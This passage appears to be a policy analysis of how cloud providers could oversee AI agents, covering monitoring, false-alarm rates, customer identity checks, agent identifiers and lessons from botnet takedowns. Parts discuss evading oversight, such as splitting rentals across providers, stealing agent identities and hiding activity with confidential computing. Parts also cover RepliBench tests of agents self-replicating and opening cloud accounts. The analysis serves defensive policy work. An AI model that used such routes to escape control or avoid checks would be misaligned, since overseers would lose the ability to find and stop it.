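Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles, which they compare to an airline's duties to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. They also rate how feasible each role is for frontier AI.

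As securers, providers protect buildings, hardware and networks, partly to prevent theft of valuable models. Heim and colleagues thought existing measures were adequate against opportunistic intruders but not against persistent experts, such as hackers working for a state. As record keepers, providers store information about customers and how they use the machines. This was highly feasible because providers already did it for billing and to detect fraud.

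As verifiers, providers check who the customer is, what type of work is running and how much computing power it has used. All three checks seemed feasible, or likely to be feasible, for the largest customers. Providers could not check which code or data a customer was using without looking at it. As enforcers, providers restrict or cut off access.

The proposed procedure for checking large AI jobs would be hard to extend to agents. The provider first lists the machines powerful enough to train a frontier model. It then identifies the customers who want them, asks what the machines are for, checks the answers with an automatic classifier and investigates the doubtful cases by hand. The first step narrows the search to a few customers, but it would rule out almost nobody if the provider were looking for agents.

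Providers could keep records and cut off accounts about as well for small tenants as for large ones, but the same is not true of verification. To verify, a provider would need to know what an agent was doing, which Heim and colleagues considered impossible to check without access to code or data. Their ratings therefore support a duty to keep records, or to act once harm is known, much better than a duty to find harmful agents.

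Work in 2026 has moved from training to the oversight of models in use. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control these models and finds that 15 already have some basis in a commercial product, though those products may not satisfy a regulator. It rates 13 of the methods adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user and three against a state-level user. It rates none adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model service itself. The ratings are largely the judgement of one researcher, Ansari. A second person repeated the readiness ratings for seven methods and gave the same rating for five.

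The assessment also concerns models that large companies host. Ansari notes that when people run open-weight models on their own computers, there is no shared point for monitoring them. If they rent a computer instead, its provider still has the billing, network and control-system records. Goemans and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that nobody had yet studied in depth whether oversight by cloud providers is feasible.

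### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a region of memory and prevents the provider's software from reading it. Before sending any data, the tenant can request a signed statement from the chip showing which software it has loaded, a step called attestation. If the signature is valid and the software is the right one, the tenant sends the data. According to Heim and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel can do this.

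On a machine set up this way, the provider can no longer read the content in memory, even if a court orders it to. It can still see the account, the payments, the size of the machine and the hours it ran. It can also see requests to its own control systems, which addresses the machine contacts and when, and how much data is exchanged. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's could still measure the chip's power use from outside.

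Confidential computing therefore changes less than it might seem for an agent on a bare machine, since the provider had mostly promised not to read the content anyway. It would matter more to a company that hosts models, because software can't scan prompts it can't read. According to *Beyond Training*, none of the four large model services documented confidential computing for customers' requests to their models in May 2026. A law requiring providers to inspect content would give some tenants a new reason to choose confidential machines. Providers could still meet a duty to keep connection records for those machines.

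Attestation might also help with oversight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how customers could prove selected facts about their computing to a provider or regulator without revealing their code or data. For example, a customer might prove that a machine had started with an approved agent program and its activity log switched on. This would not show that the agent behaved well afterwards, because its behavior also depends on the instructions, web pages and model responses it receives later. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that these methods still needed full testing in commercial use.

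### Few harmful tenants, many false alarms

When harmful tenants are rare, most of even a very accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 tenants, of whom 100 are doing harm, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

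In general, if p is the share of tenants who are harmful, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The table varies the figures for the same million tenants.

| Harmful tenants | Share caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
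|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |

When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. A detector that misses half the harmful tenants but raises a tenth as many false alarms as the one in the first row has more reliable alarms.

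To illustrate with a real classifier, the last row uses the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for detecting training. In their test, 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct, largely because about 62 per cent of the runs were training. With the same error rates and one target in 10,000, about one alarm in 310 would be correct.

The other rates in the table are assumptions, and establishing them for agents would take a large test. Canale and Soulis ran nine harmless workloads five times each. Even if a detector made no mistakes in 45 independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without an error. The table also assumes that the provider checks each tenant once. Checking every day would produce more false alarms, though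 some would concern the same tenants.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does next. An automatic email asking 1,000 innocent tenants to check their machines would be a minor nuisance. Suspending them all could take down 1,000 businesses' websites, and reporting them to the police would be worse. If an employee spent half an hour on each alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first row of the table would take about 550 hours, and reviewing those in the last row would take more than 15,000.

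A second signal can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of harmful tenants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, and the provider acts only when both signals agree. The provider would then act on about 89 of the 99 harmful tenants that the first detector found, and on only about 10 of the 1,000 innocent ones it flagged. This makes 90 per cent of the alarms correct, although the provider misses 11 harmful tenants instead of one.

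Goemans and colleagues suggest that a provider might have grounds to inspect particular logs if a classifier flagged possibly dangerous content and the tenant's computing use also spiked, provided it could protect privacy while doing so.

In practice, two signals are often wrong in the same cases. A large, harmless backup job might cause bursts of both network traffic and requests to the control systems, setting off both detectors. If the second signal wrongly flagged half of the 1,000 innocent tenants instead of 1 per cent, 500 false alarms would remain and only 15 per cent of alarms would be right. Confirming that a tenant runs an agent would not help much. If a quarter of the innocent tenants flagged by the first detector ran agents, even a perfect agent detector would leave 250 of them flagged, and 28 per cent of alarms would be right.

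Evidence from outside the machine, such as a victim's complaint or knowledge of the customer, is less likely to repeat the first detector's mistakes. For example, a security company that tests other firms' networks with their permission may look exactly like an attacker. A provider that has verified the company's business can check whether the traffic fits that business before cutting it off.

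## Checking who the customer is

A provider can judge whether odd traffic fits a tenant's business only if it knows what that business is. For most small tenants, it has only a name, an email address and a working payment card. Since 2021, two US presidents, California's legislature, members of Congress and Microsoft have proposed making providers find out more about their customers. Nearly all of these proposals target people who train very large AI models or rent American machines from abroad, so they would not cover most tenants who run agents.

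### How banks do it

Suppose the furniture importer opens a business account at an American bank. The bank checks the company's name, address and tax number against documents or official registers. It then asks who owns or controls the company, because one company can own another and hide the person who gives the orders. US rules require the bank to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent, plus one person who runs the business. Banks call these people the beneficial owners.

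Next the bank rates the risk. A furniture importer with regular suppliers needs little attention. If its owners lived in a country under sanctions, or nobody could explain where its money came from, the bank would ask for more evidence and review the account more often. While the account is open, the bank compares its activity with what the importer said it would do, updates the customer's records when something changes, and sends the government a confidential report if it suspects a crime. It keeps its identity records for five years after the account closes.

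Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers evaded the reports by splitting their transactions into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

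Other customers hid behind shell companies. To expose them, the US Treasury planned a register of the people who control companies, and Egan and Heim expected it to start in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider could not rely on the register to check who controlled an American customer.

### A check for the largest AI customers

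Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require a similar check for anyone who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most capable. Providers could work out each customer's total from billing records, without looking at any code. A customer nearing the threshold would have to pass the check before crossing it.

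The provider would collect much of the information a bank does, including proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the owners' names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was renting it to others. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for instance because they were on a sanctions list, had unclear funding or wanted far more computing than the leading models needed.

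The scheme covers training, not the computing used to run finished models. But in a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more machines. They write that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Their threshold would undercut that advice, because an agent buying its first few machines would fall far below it.

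The US government never adopted the scheme as a whole, although the Commerce Department soon proposed a rule with several of the same parts.

### The Commerce Department's rule

That rule is based on two executive orders. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make US providers verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks and disappearing before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

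The department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. Its identity check had no minimum size and covered every foreign customer who rented computing infrastructure, even on a free trial. It also applied to foreign resellers of American providers' services. Providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign, then collect each one's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses from which the customer used the account, and identify the beneficial owners. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify their procedures to the department every year. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption.

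The requirement to report training runs was much narrower. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of learning of it, but only if the model met technical conditions that the department was to set. Until the department set them, Biden's order used 10^26 operations on a very large cluster as the test.

Public comments closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept its mandate for the identity check, but it doesn't seem to have used that mandate to create a general duty. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to make cloud providers screen their AI customers, according to The News International's *Microsoft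 urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

### California's cluster duties

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Most of it concerned developers, but one part applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. Many smaller cloud companies would have had no duties under the bill.

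The check would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which initially meant more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million. The bill would have required the operator to record the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would have repeated the check each time the customer came back for that much computing. It would also have had to keep the network addresses and times of access, hold records of its compliance for seven years and show those records to the state's attorney general on request.

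SB 1047 went further than the federal proposals by also requiring operators to be able to promptly shut down everything such a customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models but does not require operators of computing clusters to check who their customers are.

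### Bills on remote access to chips

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. A House bill from July of that year would have banned such rentals to customers in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because American providers would lose business and the ban would be hard to enforce. They also thought renting gave the US government more control than selling, since a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time.

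The later Remote Access Security Act is more flexible. It would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled technology, as it can for exports. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't pass it. The House passed another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. A provider that needs a licence to serve certain foreigners would have to find out who they are, even when they rent through a company based elsewhere, though the bill doesn't list what providers must ask their customers.

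Existing rules already cover a few cases. In May 2025 the department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In December 2026 The News International reported that American lawmakers were still looking into whether Chinese companies could get AI computing through US cloud providers, which suggests Congress had not closed the gap.

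### Microsoft's framework

The newest proposal, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), asks governments to expand customer checks to several kinds of company in the AI supply chain. Microsoft itself would have to carry out these checks. Providers would check customers who want "frontier-scale compute" or elevated access to high-risk AI capabilities. They would establish who was getting the access and who ultimately controlled it, and watch for signs of compromise, evasion or serious misuse.

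A customer who rents very little hardware could therefore still need a check because of what a model can do. Since April 2025, OpenAI has voluntarily done something similar, asking organisations that use its developer service for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models.

Checking for compromised accounts is also useful, because the customer may be honest and someone else may be using the account. Microsoft wants governments to agree on a minimum standard for these checks, including what should trigger a closer look, how to verify owners, and how long-term monitoring and record keeping should work. Otherwise, criminals could choose the country with the weakest checks.

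Smith presented the company's plans in Washington on 8 December. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to give a government agency the power to impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The News International reports that Smith also linked customer checks to open-weight models. The link makes sense for agents, since a cloud provider may be the only company that can ask who is running such a model.

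The proposals differ greatly in the smallest customer they would reach.

| Proposal | Smallest customer it would check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | One buying enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 | Research proposal that no government has adopted whole |
| Commerce Department, identity check | Any foreign customer, even on a free trial | Proposed in January 2024; the 2021 order behind it stands, but there is no sign of a general duty |
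| Commerce Department, training reports | A foreign customer training a very large model | Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | One using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | A foreign customer using controlled chips, where the department requires a licence | The House passed it in January 2026 |
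| Microsoft, 2026 | One seeking frontier-scale computing or elevated access to a high-risk capability | A call for legislation |

### Why size is the wrong trigger for agents

In the example from Heim and colleagues, reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. A tenant who ran an open-weight model day and night on one server with eight such chips would use 2,920 chip-days a year and take about 1,850 years to reach the threshold. The furniture importer, who rents no AI chips, would never reach it.

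Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the importer's machine is the same kind that a small online shop would rent. Any threshold low enough to include the agent would include the shop too. A legislator who wants to cover small agents has to either require checks on nearly everyone or select tenants by something other than size. The Commerce Department's identity check came close to the first option for foreigners, but it exempted Americans.

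Other triggers for an identity check might be a payment card that doesn't match the account holder, a new account that suddenly asks for hundreds of machines, or a credible complaint from a victim. These triggers would spare most tenants the check, but the check would come too late to prevent the first harm.

Customers can also stay below a threshold by splitting their purchases. Someone who needs 60,000 chips could rent 12,000 from each of five providers, and no provider would see the total. This is awkward for training, because the chips working on one model have to exchange a lot of data, and connections between companies' data centres are much slower than those inside one. Agents rarely have that problem. An operator running a thousand agents on separate jobs can put a hundred on each of ten clouds with almost no disadvantage.

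Egan and Heim foresaw splitting and compared it to structuring in banking. They expected each provider to detect one customer posing as several, and they wanted providers to share information to recognise a customer buying from several companies. But American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, so they asked the government for guidance. Sharing also works only if providers hold details that can be matched. A fraudster can use a different email address at every provider for free, but getting a new verified identity for each one takes money and effort. Even a modest identity check at every provider might therefore be more useful for matching customers than a thorough one at only the largest.

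### The check in the four situations

A customer check would do little for the dental clinics whose own agent is deleting X-rays. They are a legitimate business, and their customer file would contain no sign of the deletions. A phone number for someone who can stop the agent at night would help, but a provider could ask for that without verifying anyone's identity.

These checks are meant to catch customers like the fraudster with the stolen card. If the provider compared the card with an identity document, the mismatch might stop the fraud before any pensioner got a letter. A determined fraudster could still use stolen identity documents, set up a shell company or buy an account that someone else had verified. Each of these takes time and money and may leave a trail, so the check would probably deter casual fraudsters much more than organised groups.

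For the hijacked school server, the check would correctly identify the school district but would not reveal the attacker. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes real agent-driven attacks in Microsoft's cloud that used compromised service principals, which are identities that programs use to log in. The attackers explored tenants' systems, deleted resources and tried to get more credentials. However carefully Microsoft had checked those tenants when they signed up, the attackers would still have been acting under a legitimate customer's identity.

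Banks face the same problem when a thief takes over an account. A copy of the customer's passport doesn't help them detect the takeover, so they check where the log-in comes from and whether the payment is unusual. Microsoft's proposal to look for signs of compromise would also require monitoring after sign-up, which produces many false alarms when harm is rare.

The start-up that closed while its trading agent kept paying the bills would have passed a check when it signed up. Only a later check could show that nobody was responsible for the account any more. Once a year, a provider could look up whether the company still exists and ask a named person to confirm that they are still responsible for the account. An email with a link would be a weak test, since the agent might read the start-up's mail and click the link itself. If nobody responded, the provider could pause the machines and keep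 the files for some months, in case the owner had missed the messages.

This re-check is a small part of the banks' procedure, and in the computing proposals it is mainly a way to catch growing computing use or changed risks. For agents, it may be among the most useful parts. It costs less than continuous monitoring, it doesn't require the provider to read any content, and a business that still has staff can easily pass.

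### From the customer to the agent

Knowing the tenant may not be enough to find the operator. A software company might run agents for 5,000 small businesses from a single cloud account. The cloud provider's check would identify the software company but not the businesses its agents act for. To address a similar problem, Egan and Heim proposed asking customers about anyone they sublet computing to. Even when the tenant and the operator are the same, a victim that sees only a network address can't tell which of the operator's agents was responsible.

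The main alternative, developed by Alan Chan and colleagues, is to identify the agents themselves. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers for agents, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a copy working for one user. This matters because two copies of the same model can have different instructions and owners.

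*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, treats the link between an agent and a responsible person as a separate component called identity binding. Without that link, an identifier could show that the same agent had visited two websites, but not whom to hold responsible. The paper also discusses certification, in which someone vouches for particular facts about an agent, such as its behavior or safeguards.

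South, Marro and colleagues, with Chan among them, worked out how this could build on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) uses three signed digital statements. Applied to the importer, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. An identity service verifies an employee of the importer and issues a statement that identifies the employee.
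2. The agent gets its own statement, which identifies it and describes what kind of system it is.
3. The employee signs a delegation, for instance allowing the agent to read bookings and pay port fees until the end of the month.
4. The shipping line's system verifies the signatures and refuses requests that the delegation doesn't cover.

If the agent still got into a forbidden part of the system, the shipping line could give the agent's identifier to the identity service and ask who was responsible. The shipping line might not need to know the employee's name before then. Similarly, a number plate lets the police find a car's registered keeper without showing the keeper's name to everyone on the road.

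A cloud provider could issue such identifiers to agents on its machines, or accept them from a service it trusts. If the provider closed an account, it could revoke the identifiers that depended on that account, so other companies would know to stop dealing with those agents. Microsoft, which sells identity software for agents, wants every agent to have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. It also wants controls outside the model to enforce those limits and keep records that others can verify.

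A malicious agent can leave off its identifier, as a driver can remove a number plate, and use a website as if it were a person. Identifiers would therefore help most where services refuse unidentified programs or limit their access, which would require a way to tell programs from people. Intruders can also steal identifiers. The service principals that Weizman and Mudi describe were already identities for software, and the attackers got in by stealing them.

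An identifier would also remain valid if a malicious web page caused the agent to misbehave. The operator would be easy to find, which would help with repairs and compensation, but only after the harm had happened.

### Whether agents can open accounts by themselves

Checking who customers are might also stop an escaped agent from renting its own machines. The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the skills an agent would need for this in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks. The five models it evaluated could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass customer identity checks. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

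Those models are now far behind the best available. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified settings and covered more than opening accounts, so the figure isn't the chance that an agent could pass a real provider's check. But progress has been fast, and legislators shouldn't assume that a check that stopped models in early 2025 would stop those of late 2026.

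An escaped agent may not need to open an account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used strangers' accounts, so even the strictest identity check on those customers would not have hindered them. An agent could also keep using an account its operator had opened for it, as with the defunct start-up.

Identity checks are therefore more reliable for making sure that a person answers for each account than for keeping agents out of the cloud. For accountability, it doesn't matter who fills in the form, as long as a real person or company has accepted responsibility and the provider can reach them.

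### Privacy, honesty and small accounts

Collecting identity documents from millions of tenants would create a valuable target for thieves, and a breach could expose people who had only rented a server. Providers can reduce this risk by having a specialist verify each customer and storing only the result themselves. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) goes further, describing a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which a website could accept without learning who that person is. This proof might keep out some automated sign-ups, but it wouldn't by itself let a victim find the operator. To hold operators responsible, a system must let somebody recover their names, at least under a court order.

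Some tenants have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an activist running a website that would be dangerous to own openly. Egan and Heim avoid most of this conflict between anonymity and identity checks by checking only a few very large customers. A scheme for agents can't do the same, because exempting small accounts to protect the activist would also protect fraudsters. One compromise would be to let unverified tenants rent a machine or two, with limits on how many other computers they may contact, and to verify them before lifting those limits. A website that mostly answers visitors could run within the limits, but a tenant whose agent messages thousands of pensioners would soon need to be verified.

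Customers may also lie about what they are doing. Egan and Heim concede that providers would often find it hard to verify a stated purpose, especially if the customer uses confidential computing. But the provider could still compare the stated purpose with later activity. If a customer registered as a furniture importer and then began probing thousands of network addresses, the provider would have grounds to ask for an explanation. If the contract required truthful answers, the provider would also have another reason to suspend the account.

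Providers also object to the cost of such checks and warn that customers would move to countries without them. The strength of these objections depends heavily on how the checks are designed. Asking customers once a year to confirm who is responsible for an account would be a minor expense, but collecting and verifying identity documents for every customer would add work to a business whose customers expect to rent a machine within minutes.

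## Complaints, quarantine and disconnection: what internet providers learned

Even a cloud provider that knows who all its tenants are may first learn from a victim that one of their machines is doing harm. Internet service providers, which connect homes and offices to the internet, have handled such complaints since the 1990s. Many involved botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely and use to send spam or attack websites. The owner of a hijacked computer usually does not know it has been hijacked, much like the school district whose server an outsider's agent has taken over. Researchers have measured what happened when providers warned these customers, quarantined them or cut off the host that controlled a botnet.

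### How complaints reach a provider

*Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set out an internet standard under which an organisation receives complaints about its users at "abuse@" followed by its domain name, so a victim can write to the right department without knowing anybody there. Crocker warned that a standard mailbox would also be easier to flood with junk.

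Even genuine complaints can be overwhelming. An average-sized internet or hosting provider can easily receive thousands a day, including copyright claims and reports of attacks, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017). Software can sort them only if they arrive in a predictable form. Email companies used to design their own formats, so every recipient had to write a separate program for each. Shafranovich and others (2010) published a common format with fixed fields for details such as the kind of abuse, the source address and the time.

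Shared blocklists also put pressure on providers. Organisations such as Spamhaus list network addresses that have sent spam, and mail companies refuse messages from them. Customers whose mail bounces then call their provider. Those calls cost the provider money, which gives it a reason to deal with the spam. But each list covers only part of the problem. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 lists in which over 99 per cent of the entries appeared on just one list, and an estimate that 15 public lists of malware sites together caught less than a fifth of what they should have. A listing can also outlast the customer who caused it. This is a particular problem in the cloud, where the next tenant to get the address may have its mail refused.

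Detailed complaints work better than vague ones. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran an experiment with websites spreading malicious software. Within a day of a detailed notice, 32 per cent of the sites were clean, compared with 13 per cent of sites that got no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Notices with little detail worked about as well as none, and a second notice from another sender didn't help.

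*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied 760,935 website hijackings and found that contacting the site's manager directly raised the likelihood of cleanup by more than 50 per cent and shortened infections by at least 62 per cent. The study was observational, and managers who are easy to contact may also be more careful, so the effect of the contact itself could be smaller. But both studies suggest that a cloud provider needs a way to reach a tenant directly and should include the evidence in the complaint it passes on.

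### A few providers had most of the infected machines

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) examined which companies were in a position to stop botnets. It used data from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used for real mail. From 2005 to 2008 the trap received 63 billion spam messages from about 138 million network addresses. Most spam at the time came from botnets, so each address probably belonged to at least one infected machine. Of the thousands of internet providers in the world, ten accounted for around 30 per cent of the addresses and 50 for over half.

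Regulators could therefore reach much of the problem through a few dozen well-known companies. Providers of similar size, some of them in the same country, differed by a factor of 100 or more in how many infected machines were on their networks. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that providers had a lot of freedom to decide how hard to fight infections.

Many internet providers were not trying very hard to deal with infected machines. One provider with over four million customers told the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 infected customers a month. If 5 per cent of its customers' machines were infected, a typical estimate at the time, it had about 200,000 infected customers. Even at 1 per cent, or 40,000 customers, it would have been contacting one in 40 of them each month.

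Cloud computing is concentrated too, so a duty on the largest providers would cover a large share of tenants. But the botnet finding doesn't show that harmful agents would be at those companies. The infected computers belonged to ordinary people who used ordinary internet providers, whereas a criminal who sets up an agent can choose the host least likely to object.

### National schemes against botnets

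Japan, Germany, Australia and the United States all tried to get internet providers to do more. None of the four schemes forced providers to take part.

Japan began a five-year project, the Cyber Clean Center, in 2006. Two government ministries formed its steering committee, and specialist organisations worked on prevention, virus removal and countermeasures, according to APWG's *Model Desktop Clean Up Programs* (2013). The project gave providers data to identify their infected customers. By 2010 it included 76 providers covering 90 per cent of the country's internet users, according to Krebs on Security (2010). Yet in January 2011 the project was alerting only about 1,400 users a month, and about a third of them downloaded the cleaning tools, according to Dark Reading's *Anti-Botnet Efforts Still Nascent, But Groups Hopeful*. The one provider in van Eeten and colleagues' example was contacting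 nearly as many people.

Germany's government paid for cleanup help that individual providers might not have offered. Its advice centre, later known as Botfrei, was a joint project of the internet industry's association and the federal office for information security, according to Virus Bulletin's *Worldwide anti-botnet initiatives* (2010). The interior ministry funded it, according to Softpedia's *Government Sponsored Anti-Botnet Initiative Launched in Germany*. Providers could refer infected customers to the centre instead of talking them through a cleanup themselves, which was some of the most expensive work.

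Australia's industry association wrote a voluntary code with the government. The code took effect in December 2010, according to the Australian Government's *icode Review*, and was meant to give providers a consistent way to inform and help customers. Less than a year later Paller (2011), of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the US government that the code had reduced the number of infected machines only insignificantly. He suggested that an American version should aim to halve it. The United States nevertheless based its own voluntary code on Australia's. eWeek's *White House Enlists Government, Industry in Botnet Offensive* describes a wider programme that also relied on voluntary principles, consumer education and information sharing.

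It is unclear whether any of this worked. Van Eeten and colleagues found limited evidence that public policies reduced infections, and the Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) summarises the same research as showing that government efforts seemed to help. A later study of Conficker, a widespread computer worm, found that national schemes had no clear effect. Countries with a scheme may also differ from others in ways that affect infections, such as rates of software piracy.

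The uncertainty is partly because the schemes often counted warnings and downloads, which measure effort. To find out whether a duty on cloud providers worked, a legislator would need to measure results, such as how long machines kept attacking others after the first complaint. All four schemes were also voluntary, so they offer little evidence on what a compulsory one would achieve.

### Warning customers or quarantining them

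*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), written by three engineers at the American provider Comcast, collects advice on what a provider should do once it suspects an infection. It recommends combining several signs of infection to avoid accusing the wrong customer, and notifying customers in more than one way. It also recommends considering a walled garden, a quarantine in which customers can reach only certain websites and see a warning when they open a browser.

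*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) compared quarantine with email notices at a European provider with several million customers. The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. These customers had cameras, storage drives or other devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that spreads by scanning the internet for badly protected devices. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains, including online banking, webmail and sources of cleaning tools. They also received the same information by email.

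The researchers kept watching for another 21 days so that they would not count a device as clean when it was only inactive. They also observed the provider's business customers, who got no notice and were not part of the random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
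| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The emails had no measurable effect. Quarantined customers recovered more often than those who got no notice, and a difference at least this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time if quarantine had no effect (p = 0.036). But the groups were small. At the no-notice rate, about 30 of the 40 quarantined customers would have been clean, so quarantine accounts for roughly seven extra cleanups.

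Most infections ended without help, probably in part because Mirai disappears when a device restarts. Businesses tend to leave their equipment on, which may be why their infections lasted longer. Cloud servers also run for months without a restart, and an intruder's agent may save its files where they survive a restart. A cloud provider that did nothing should therefore expect a smaller share of cases to end on their own than the 74 per cent in the table.

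Quarantine was more work for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got only an email. Çetin and colleagues doubted that many providers would expand quarantine, because they would pay for it while most of the benefit went to others. Even this provider acted on only one outside feed of infected addresses, which listed about a tenth of the infected machines the researchers could see.

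### McColo, and hosts that tolerate abuse

These methods assume that the provider wants the abuse to stop. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the controllers of several major botnets, and complaints to it had no effect. The two networks that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Computers all over the world remained infected, but the botnets' controllers could no longer tell them to send spam.

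Spamhaus reported in *Another one bytes the dust* that it saw about 60 per cent fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, partly because some companies counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. On 15 November McColo found another network to connect it, and the botnets resumed sending spam until that network also disconnected McColo a few hours later.

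Spam began to rise again two weeks after the McColo shutdown and was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, according to Google data reported in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets to survive the next disconnection. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam temporarily sent less, although the total volume recovered.

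Disconnecting a single host, McColo, reduced spam worldwide for about four months. That was a worthwhile result and took only two companies' decisions, but the criminals lost only their hosting. Many of the controllers had already moved to McColo from Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline that autumn, and Spamhaus saw some of them move on to Russia. Spamhaus also assumed that the disconnection had set back police investigations into McColo's customers.

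An agent that uses a model over the internet has a weak point similar to the botnets'. If the model developer refuses its requests, the agent's program can keep running but can't decide what to do next. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented machine lacks this weak point, so someone would have to find and stop each copy.

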